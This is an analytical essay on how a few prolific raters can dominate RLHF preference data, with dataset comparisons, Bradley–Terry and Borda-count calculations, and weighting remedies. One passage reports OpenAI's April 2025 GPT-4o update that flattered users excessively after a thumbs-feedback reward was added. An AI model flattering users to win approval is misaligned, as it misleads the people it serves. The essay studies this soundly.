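### Whether the select workers differed

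The paper documents the concentration but offers little evidence on whether the busiest raters preferred different responses. The demographic survey shows that the select workers were younger. None of the 28 who answered was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the 115 general workers, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. They were somewhat more likely to have a degree (71% compared with 64%), but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's age or education to their choices.

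Anthropic's public data does not show which rater made each comparison, according to Zhang and colleagues' table. Nobody outside the company can therefore recalculate the share of comparisons made by the top raters, give each rater the same total weight, or check whether the 20 prolific workers preferred longer answers than the others did.

Anthropic also used the same workforce to measure its success. Raters chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses, and the researchers turned these choices into a score for each model. The scores rose with training. But if the reward model had learned preferences peculiar to the select workers, responses that suited those preferences would also have won more often in the test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that users should prefer the trained model if the raters represent them well. The researchers also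 used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which do not depend on the raters' preferences.

### Volunteers and "power users"

Concentration also occurs among unpaid contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project to give researchers an open alternative to companies' private feedback data. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. They wrote the users' messages and the assistant's replies, scored messages for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and ranked competing replies.

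The average is misleading because a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. Kilcher and colleagues plot how unevenly people contributed but do not state what share came from the most active contributors, so the dataset can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. They also think some volunteers may have used automated tools to enter data.

The project's design encouraged heavy use by giving volunteers points for each task and ranking them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points for a reply depended on how other users later ranked it, and a volunteer could lose points if others voted the reply down. This discouraged spam but also rewarded people for writing what the most active rankers liked.

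OpenAssistant had several volunteers rank the same replies and combined their rankings with a voting method, so others could outvote a power user on any one set of replies. Anthropic's dataset lacked this safeguard because a single rater judged each pair. OpenAssistant's power users could still rank a great many sets and write many of the replies that others ranked.

Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey announced on the project's Discord chat server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Respondents made up about 2% of all volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to the typical volunteer but possibly a better guide to the people who produced most of the data.

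The researchers warn that the uneven contributions probably over-represent the values and interests of the most engaged users. This is a reasonable inference from the concentration of contributions, but they did not test it by comparing those users' rankings with those of other volunteers, and they call for more research on the effect.

### Datasets that spread the work

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and asked each to hold six conversations with AI models on topics of their choice: two about anything at all, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Some people held more or fewer than six, for instance because they lost count, and the total came to 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Someone who held exactly six supplied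 less than 0.1% of the total.

Kirk and colleagues also kept the countries with the most active survey takers from dominating their sample. Prolific's members outside Britain and the United States are mostly in Europe and North America, so a single study open to everyone would probably have filled up with people from a few countries. The researchers instead set up 33 separate country studies and divided the places so that each region of the world had a similar number. They also recruited samples of Britons and Americans matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they still tended to be white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. The two census-matched samples also skewed the overall group towards Britain and America.

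PRISM is small by industry standards. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, built a larger dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, and the busiest held 249 conversations. Each conversation had two to four turns, so the busiest rater made at most about 1,000 comparisons, less than 0.5% of the data.

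These figures also show that no small group dominated. A few dominant raters would have pulled the average far above the median, but it was slightly below, at about 65 comparisons per rater. Community Alignment shows that a company can collect a large dataset without relying on a few prolific raters, though the company had to recruit thousands of people and pay them $28 to $90 an hour, compared with the £9 an hour that PRISM paid.

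*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a smaller project on how AI agents should handle private information, has the strictest limit on how much each rater can contribute. It recruited 599 people through Prolific and accepted only one submission of six items from each, so no rater could supply much more than the average share of the dataset, about 0.17%.

| Dataset | Raters | Work per rater | The busiest raters |
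|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | Uncertain | Unknown | About 20 people made about 80% of the data at one stage |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,500 | Average of about 46 tasks | "Power users", with no top share given |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Median of 6 conversations | Quota of 6 conversations, which some exceeded |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | Median of 26 conversations | 249 conversations |
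| PrivacyAlign (2026) | 599 | 6 items | 6 items |

A tight limit on judgements per rater rules out the consistency test that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, which needs hundreds of judgements from each person and couldn't be applied to people who judged six items. It also leaves little data for learning what any one person likes, which is why Zhang and colleagues present their larger number of conversations per rater as an advantage. Community Alignment is probably the best compromise of the three, because it has enough comparisons from each person to study individual tastes, but no one person contributes much of the total.

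Spreading the work does not ensure that raters can express what they want, because they can only choose between the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found wide disagreement about the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. Some people writing about a loss, for example, might want comfort that draws on their faith, and others might not. But when the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Instructing the model to generate four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Without such a step, even a balanced group of raters could be choosing mostly between answers that reflect similar values.

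### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test whether model rankings depend on who does the rating. They ranked the 21 models by how often people scored each one above its rivals, then repeated the ranking for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Raters who choose their own topics can therefore influence which model looks best through that choice as well as through their scores.

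When the researchers repeatedly ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, the rankings varied so much that the top ten were hard to separate. Some of the regional shifts could therefore be noise, since splitting by region leaves fewer people in each group.

A second test addressed the problem of relying on a few people more directly, by simulating a small group choosing one model for everybody. The researchers drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the census-matched samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how much the whole population liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less.

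They also drew groups of 100 from only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Drawing from only one group tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the American sample, groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of white people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited people who were not white less well.

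These results support recruiting more raters, but they don't measure the harm from a concentrated dataset. The small groups in the test were drawn at random, while prolific raters select themselves. Each participant had also rated only a handful of conversations, so part of the error in a group of 20 came from having so few ratings. Thousands of comparisons from each of 20 prolific raters would show those raters' tastes much more precisely, but wouldn't make them more typical of everyone else.

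No choice of raters would have produced a model that pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a given participant's favourite when shown with three others.

### AI judges

Some comparisons now involve no human rater. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022, eight months after the paper on its prolific raters. To judge harmlessness, an AI model read two responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and picked the response that better fit the principle. The reward model learned from these choices. Human raters still compared responses for helpfulness.

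This removes prolific raters from part of the process, but influence remains concentrated. If a single AI judge makes every comparison, the top share is 100%, and any quirk in its judgement affects the whole dataset. The people who write the principles also gain influence, and there may be fewer of them than there were raters. However, outsiders can read and criticise published principles, which they can't do with the unstated tastes of 20 anonymous workers.

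Human raters can also influence an AI judge indirectly. In one version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a model that Anthropic had already trained on human helpfulness comparisons. If those comparisons had trained it to rate long or confident answers higher, it could have done the same when judging harm.

AI judges are common in research too. Zhang and colleagues tested how well different training methods could teach a model certain values, using GPT-4o instead of PRISM's original raters to choose the preferred response in each pair. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-4o correctly identified which response was more secular or more traditional in 86% of cases. For a second contrast, self-expression versus economic and physical security, it was right in 78%. A single judge may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, which would matter more than random errors at the same rate.

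Feedback can also combine human and AI judgement. PrivacyAlign's raters saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses, but only after they had submitted a first verdict and explained it in at least 12 words. The researchers hid the comparison until then so that it would not anchor that verdict.

### Feedback from users

Developers can also learn from their users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a response. Most users usually ignore the buttons, so the feedback comes from a self-selected minority. Frequent users also see more responses, so they have more chances to click.

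Suppose 900 people each read 5 responses a week, 100 people each read 50, and everyone rates one response in 100. The casual users give 45 ratings a week and the frequent users give 50, so a tenth of the users provide more than half of the feedback. If frequent users are also more likely to rate a response, their share is larger.

A rater's general harshness largely cancels out when they compare responses, but it still affects individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If generous users tend to ask for poems and harsh users for computer code, the model may appear better at poems than it is.

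In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. The company withdrew the update within days. In an account published the following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The account did not show whether a small group of frequent clickers was responsible, and flattery may appeal to most people who click.

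### Rating firms and current disclosure

Companies still use human reviewers. According to Anthropic's notice on model training, reviewers evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Many developers now hire specialist firms for this work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists Turing, Mercor and Scale AI among these firms. Anthropic has used another, Surge AI.

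A rating firm may set its own rules for raters without the developer's knowledge. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a leaked Surge AI document listed websites to trust or avoid in work on Claude. Anthropic said it had not known of the list, which Surge AI had reportedly drawn up on its own. A developer may also not know how a firm divides the work among raters. If it buys comparisons from a firm, it can calculate the share that came from the most active raters only if the firm identifies the rater for each comparison, by a label such as an ID number.

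Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their leading models as of May 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 a year earlier to about 41, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions and made some stricter. On the 12 questions about how companies acquired their data, IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. IBM's score suggests that companies can disclose this information despite competition.

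A company could earn a perfect score without revealing that 20 raters made 80% of its comparisons. The index scores companies on whether they disclose their five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions they gave workers, and how they paid and protected them, but not how many workers there were or how they shared the work. The disclosures it covers matter for workers' rights, which is one of the index's main concerns.

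Legal requirements have not produced this information either. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data under 12 headings. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither identified specific datasets. Both gave only broad categories, such as public information, data from users who had not opted out, data from human evaluators and synthetic data. Summaries this broad show that people gave feedback, but not how many.

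Technical reports have a similar weakness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose raters and combine their judgements in very different ways, and often explain their reasons only partly or not at all. Relying on 20 prolific raters would be a serious flaw if a developer wanted them to stand in for the public, but it might be adequate if the developer wanted facts that the public doesn't know and the raters were experts in the subject. Readers need to know both the number of raters and the reason for choosing them to check whether the developer achieved its aim.

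For Community Alignment, the number of raters, the median number of comparisons per rater and the amount of work done by the busiest rater are enough to rule out the kind of concentration that Anthropic described in 2022. A company could publish the same three figures for a private dataset without releasing the data or exposing its prompts or anyone's identity.

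## What a reward model learns from unequal contributions

Researchers can calculate how far the busiest raters move a reward model if they know how many comparisons each rater made and how often each preferred one kind of answer. The data behind commercial assistants is private, so this section uses one invented example throughout.

In a hypothetical dataset, 20 people make 40 comparisons each between answers in two styles, such as short and blunt (A) and longer and gentler (B). They choose A 70% of the time. Another 200 people make one comparison each and choose A 40% of the time.

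The 20 busy people make 800 of the 1,000 comparisons and choose A in 560 of them. The other 200 people make the remaining 200 comparisons and choose A in 80. Style A therefore wins 640 comparisons, or 64%. But the average person chooses A only 43% of the time, since (20 × 0.70 + 200 × 0.40) / 220 ≈ 0.43.

### The reward gap

The standard loss has one term for each comparison, so it fits the reward model to the 64%. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let q be the share of comparisons that A wins. The Bradley–Terry formula turns d into a predicted probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the average loss is

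loss = −q × log P − (1 − q) × log(1 − P).

The slope of this loss with respect to d is P − q. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of comparisons that A won, which gives

d = log(q / (1 − q)).

A share of 64% gives a gap of +0.58, so the reward model scores A higher. The average person's 43% would give −0.29, and B would score higher. The 220 people and their preferences are the same in both cases. The sign changes because the first calculation gives more weight to people who made more comparisons, while the second weights everyone equally.

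This assumes that the answers differ only in style, that each person has a fixed chance of choosing A, and that the reward model can give each style whatever score fits best.

### The effective number of raters

A headcount of 220 makes this dataset look broader than it is. A better summary is the effective number of raters,

N = 1/Σs²,

where s is each person's share of the comparisons and Σ means a sum over everyone. If 220 people contribute equally, N is 220. Political scientists use the same formula to measure how many parties really matter in a parliament where a few hold most of the seats.

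In the example, each busy person has a share of 0.04 and each of the others 0.001. The sum of the squares is 20 × 0.0016 + 200 × 0.000001 = 0.0322, so N is about 31. Without the 200 occasional raters, N would be 20.

Spreading the occasional raters' share of the work over more people would hardly raise N further. If 20 people supply 80% of the comparisons, as they once did in the data Bai and colleagues described, their squared shares add up to at least 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, the total when they split the work equally. The other raters can only add to this sum, so N, its reciprocal, can't exceed 1/0.032 = 31.25, whether the remaining 20% comes from 200 people or 20,000. An uneven split among the 20 lowers that limit. If one of them supplied 40% of all the comparisons and the other 19 split another 40%, N would be below 6.

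### When concentration causes bias

Whether a dataset is biased depends on whether people who rate more also choose differently from those who rate less. The effective number of raters can't show this because it contains no information about what anyone prefers.

Let n be the number of comparisons a person makes and p the chance that this person chooses A. The pooled rate, which counts every comparison equally, is

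pooled rate = mean(n × p) / mean(n).

The covariance of n and p measures whether they rise and fall together:

Cov(n, p) = mean(n × p) − mean(n) × mean(p).

Dividing both sides of the second equation by mean(n) gives

Cov(n, p) / mean(n) = pooled rate − mean(p).

The right-hand side is the gap between the pooled rate and the average person's rate. In the example, the covariance is 0.967 and people make 4.55 comparisons on average. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.213, the 21-point gap between 64% and 43%. If busy people had the same average preference as everyone else, the covariance and the gap would both be zero, however concentrated the work was.

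Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* mentions studies of dental health, in which each patient is a cluster of teeth. People with bad teeth tend to have fewer left, so the average tooth in a study is healthier than the average patient's teeth.

The covariance formula can also be split into three parts:

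gap = correlation between n and p × √(headcount/N − 1) × standard deviation of p.

The middle part depends only on how the work is divided, and is 2.47 in the example. It multiplies the effect of any correlation between activity and preference. The example has the largest gap possible given its other figures, because all the busy people share one preference and all the occasional raters share another, which makes the correlation 1. Real people would vary within each group, so the correlation would be lower. But a correlation weak enough to ignore in a survey can still matter in a dataset this concentrated. If individual rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of just 0.1 with activity, the same division of work would move the pooled rate by about 5 points.

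### Uncertainty that extra comparisons don't remove

Concentration has a cost even without bias. Suppose that activity has nothing to do with preference, that people's rates average 50% in the population that raters come from, and that individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Twenty busy people might still happen to like A more than most. The variance of the pooled rate is

variance = (variance between people) / N + (average variance of a single choice) / (number of comparisons).

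With 1,000 comparisons divided as in the example, the typical error is 3.9 points. Treating the comparisons as 1,000 independent opinions would give an estimate of 1.6 points. If everyone made ten times as many comparisons, the second term would nearly vanish, but the error would fall only to 3.6 points because N would stay at 31. If only the 20 busy people carried on, N would drop towards 20 and the additional comparisons would eventually raise the error to about 4.5 points.

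Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own work. They asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate how well eight AI models summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis, which produced 6,960 ratings. The usual test, which treats the three raters as the only people of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test of whether the differences would hold for other raters found no significant differences. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last.

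Reaching a conventional standard of reliability would have taken 27 raters for the same 290 sentences. With three raters, no number of sentences would have been enough, because extra sentences don't average out the raters' disagreements about which model is better. One rater strongly favoured models that used more emojis, while another didn't. The three agreed barely more than chance, so a task with clearer answers would need fewer raters. Each of them did exactly a third of the work, which shows that dividing the work equally doesn't make the results reliable when there are very few raters.

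Even N may be too high, because it is calculated as if people were independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their preferences in the same direction. If the shifts between any two raters have a correlation of c, the effective number falls to N/(1 + c × (N − 1)). A correlation of 0.1 would reduce 31 to about 8, and recruiting more raters under those conditions could not raise it above 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test and do not measure the correlation. They also distinguish correlation from bias, since a shared shift moves the average by the same amount whether or not raters are correlated, while correlation only makes the average less certain.

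### From a majority of comparisons to nearly every answer

A reward gap of 0.58 is small. With that gap, the model predicts that A will win 64% of the time. But reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to get high rewards, which can lead it to choose A almost every time.

If training runs until it reaches the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the finished assistant follows

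π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. For two styles, this means

final odds of A = starting odds of A × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

With a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the final odds in favor of style A are (0.64/0.36)¹⁰, or about 315 to 1, so the assistant uses style A in about 99.7% of its answers. If the developer had given each person equal weight, the assistant would use style A in only about 5% of its answers, by the same calculation.

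*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper calculates that at 0.1, a style that 80% of people prefer would make up 99.9999% of the output. At a β of 1, A would get exactly its 64% if the starting odds were equal.

The result also depends on how often the original model used each style. If it used style A only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise A to about 76% instead of 99.7%. Raters can't make the model adopt a style that the original never uses, because zero times any reward is still zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a "preference collapse", in which a heavily lopsided original model overrides the raters' preferences, and reports that this happened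 in experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

The 99.7% figure is therefore an upper estimate for an idealised case. Developers often stop training before it reaches the best balance, and real answers vary in many ways besides style, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, likewise warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when the assistant is trained against it.

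Amplifying the majority's preference is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 64% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, users would still want the correct answer every time. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 dataset probably comes from mistakes. Amplification does harm when the minority wants something else, or when the majority exists only because a few people made most of the comparisons.

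Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that controls how varied a model's answers are separately from how closely it stays to the original model. At one setting, and with equal starting odds, the assistant would use A in 64% of its answers. This removes the amplification but not the unequal weighting of contributors, so A would still appear more often than the 43% that the average person's preferences would justify.

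### More than two responses

With two styles, the one that wins most comparisons gets the higher reward, but with three or more, it may not get the highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning when paired with each of the others.

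The proof assumes three idealised conditions: unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The reward model gets no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". Training therefore has to blend everyone's preferences into one score for each response. As with two styles, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance when the loss is lowest. A higher reward always means a higher predicted chance, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by their average actual chance of winning.

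Each comparison acts as a ballot, so a rater can cast hundreds, while a voter in an election casts one. Suppose the 20 busy people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 200 rank them B, C, A. If the busy people supply 60% of the comparisons, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate, or Borda count, is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though A wins most of its comparisons against B.

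A comes top only if the busy people supply more than two-thirds of the comparisons. In the main example they supply 80%, so A leads B by 80% to 60%, although the average person would put B far ahead. Pooled training thus gives some protection to responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, but not enough when the comparisons are this concentrated.

A Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. In the 60% case, the busy people could pretend to prefer C to B. B's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this incentive in theory but give no evidence that raters act on it. A person who makes more comparisons could change the result more by ranking falsely.

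A Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The pooled comparisons would train it to mention the grants less, which would benefit most users slightly and harm a few greatly. Weighting each person equally would not fix this, because a comparison from someone who badly needs a grant would still count the same as one from someone mildly bored by the subject. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit to users.

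Real training departs from the idealised conditions in ways that can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that some developers first take a majority vote on each pair, which leads to a rule that counts how many pairings a response wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing pooled data that record how often each choice was made.

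A reward model also uses the same parameters to score every response, so it can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can lead a model to rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Training fits the parameters to the dataset as a whole, and the most common types of comparison have the most influence. Anthropic's raters chose their own topics, so a prolific rater's favourite topics could in principle affect scores on subjects the rater never raised.

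### Equal weights and caps

One remedy is to give every person the same total weight in the loss, however many comparisons they made. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* describes the same correction for medical trials with patient groups of different sizes. A simpler alternative is to cap the number of comparisons kept from each person. A cap of 10 leaves 200 comparisons from the busy people and 200 from the others.

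| Method | A's share of weighted comparisons | Reward gap | Effective number of raters | A's share of outputs (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 64% | +0.58 | 31 | 99.7% |
| At most 10 comparisons per person | 55% | +0.20 | 73 | 88% |
| Every person counts equally | 43% | −0.29 | 220 | 5% |

The cap more than doubles the effective number of raters, but it discards 60% of the data and leaves A ahead. A cap of 5 would produce a tie. Caps work better during collection than afterwards. Suppose the developer limited each busy rater to 10 comparisons and recruited 600 new people who shared the occasional raters' tastes and made one comparison each. The dataset would still have 1,000 comparisons, but A would win 46% of them and the effective number of raters would be 357. The developer would have to find and pay those 600 people.

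Equal weighting keeps all the data but makes poor use of some of it. One person's single comparison counts as much as another person's 40, so a careless click by the first person has 40 times the influence of a click by the second. If the developer asked the same 220 people again, chance variation in their choices would move the result by about 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the pooled rate. The 1,000 weighted comparisons therefore give about as precise a result as 240 unweighted ones.

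Equal weighting also rewards people who open several accounts. Under pooling, a busy person in the example has 4% of the influence however many accounts they use. Under equal weighting, they have 0.5% with one account, but about 15% if they spread their 40 comparisons over 40 accounts. Four accounts would get around a cap of 10 comparisons per account. Both remedies therefore depend on the platform detecting when several accounts belong to the same person.

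There are compromises between pooling and equal weights. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a standard statistical method that blends each rater's own results with the group's. The weight on the rater's own results is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty about this one. If true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a busy person's 40 comparisons would get a weight of 88%, and an occasional rater's single comparison only 14%.

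Raj tested the method on PRISM's 0-to-100 scores. It predicted people's scores with 8.6% less error than applying a single adjustment to everyone, and did slightly better than treating each person separately. But it is better suited to predicting individuals' scores than to undoing the concentration of influence, because it corrects how people use the scale and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The group average it draws on also gives more weight to raters whose results are more precise, which favours those who rated more.

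Models that predict each rater's judgements separately can avoid blending them into a single score. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models were not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more training data, but were more accurate for people who agreed with others. So prolific raters may gain no special advantage from these models, but the models still predict people with unusual opinions less accurately.

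The right weighting depends on the purpose. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus statement on medical trials that assign treatments to whole groups, treats the average over individuals and the average over groups as answers to different questions. A developer should pool the comparisons to learn how a typical comparison turns out, but not to learn what a typical rater prefers.

### When active raters deserve more weight

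Equal weights treat every rater's judgement as equally valuable. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who considers some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. When preferences are close to even, the information in each comparison is proportional to the square of the share the rater considers carefully, so someone who is careful 90% of the time provides about 3.2 times as much information per comparison as someone who is careful half the time. If the most active raters are also the most careful, there is a good statistical case for giving their comparisons more weight.

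In the invented example, however, carelessness can't explain the disagreement. Random answers pull a rater's results towards 50%, and the occasional raters chose A only 40% of the time. If half their answers were random, they chose A in only 30% of the rest. The average person would then favour B more strongly than the raw figures suggest, and giving the occasional raters less weight would hide that.

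Busy people's knowledge is a stronger reason to give them extra weight. Suppose style B includes broken web links, which Anthropic's raters often failed to notice, and the busy people have learned to check for them. Their 70% would then be closer to what users would want if they knew the facts. But a developer should base extra weight on evidence of skill, because pooling rewards volume. If the developer gave each busy person three times the weight of an occasional rater, instead of the 40 times that pooling in effect gives, A would win 47% of the weighted total.

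Skill is hard to measure when people may legitimately disagree, so Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether raters agree with themselves rather than with an expert. Methods that seek out the best raters could also increase concentration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, discusses choosing both the next comparison and the person to make it according to how much the developer would learn. If the developer sent most of the work to the raters with the highest estimated reliability, a small group would do much of it by design.

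Whether skilled raters should have more influence depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide on behalf of the public. Skill makes a rater more useful in the first two roles, but in the third, giving skilled raters extra weight would resemble giving better-informed citizens more votes.

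### Equal raters and the public

Giving each rater equal weight still doesn't ensure that the results represent the public, because the raters may differ from the public. Suppose that 165 of the 220 people in the example are under 40 and choose A 35% of the time on average, while the other 55 choose it 66% of the time. If half the public is under 40, younger people are overrepresented among the raters. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each younger rater would get a weight of 0.67 and each older one a weight of 2, and A's share would rise from 43% to about 50%.

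Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested this correction on AI training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). They simulated a population in which half the people were quick to find tweets offensive and half were slow to. They then removed half of the first group's labels, and models trained on this unbalanced data were worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive. Copying the group's remaining labels to restore the balance brought the models back to the level of those trained on representative data. The correction hardly affected yes-or-no accuracy, and it did not help with hate speech overall, perhaps because few tweets contained any.

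Eckman and colleagues knew which group each simulated person belonged to and that the groups differed in a relevant way. A real developer would need to collect such details from raters and guess which ones are relevant. Weighting by age would not help if the important difference were between people who rate chatbots for money and people who never would, because a group with no raters has no ratings to weight.

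## Training experiments that test whose preferences reach the model

To measure how much the most active raters change a real model, researchers have to train models on different people's judgements and compare the results. Few have done this with AI feedback. An earlier experiment studied a similar problem in datasets of questions that people wrote for language models to answer.

### Datasets written by a few people

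Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table's shares for the five busiest writers are sums of the paper's figures for each of them, and these shares also set an upper limit on the effective number of writers.

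| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the busiest five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Effective number of writers | At most 13 | At most 10 | At most 75 |
| Accuracy without writers' IDs | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writers' IDs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |

The researchers trained BERT, a language model from Google, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example. Accuracy was higher with the code on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT could also often use the text alone to identify which of the most prolific writers had written a CommonsenseQA question.

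The researchers then tested BERT on questions by people whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions from groups of new writers than on randomly chosen questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Some writers may have written harder questions, so the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data and tested BERT on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had done worse because it hadn't learned the writer's habits. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its writers shared the work more evenly.

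Raters who provide AI feedback often write text as well as pick the better of two responses, and writing leaves more traces of the rater in the data. Anthropic's raters wrote the users' side of each conversation, and OpenAI's wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, so a prolific rater's style could enter the training data along with their preferences. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from people who contributed nothing to the training data, and OpenAI later ran a test of this kind on human feedback.

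### InstructGPT's held-out raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened candidates by how well they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, looking for about 75% agreement. It also scored their answers to sensitive prompts, usually requiring at least 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

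The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI averaged the loss over the comparisons for each prompt, so a ranking of nine responses had no more weight than a ranking of four. But a rater who ranked twice as many prompts still had twice the influence. OpenAI also accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one customer, which limited its busiest users' influence on the topics.

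OpenAI ran two tests of whether the results depended on these particular raters. First, it hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers. These raters took no screening test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original raters did. OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out raters.

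This is the best published evidence against the idea that reward models mainly learn the peculiar tastes of a few raters. If they did, their accuracy in predicting new raters' preferences would have fallen much closer to the 50% expected by chance. It fell by only 2.8 points, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance. A fall that size would require the new raters to hold the opposite preference on only about 6% of comparisons. The original raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

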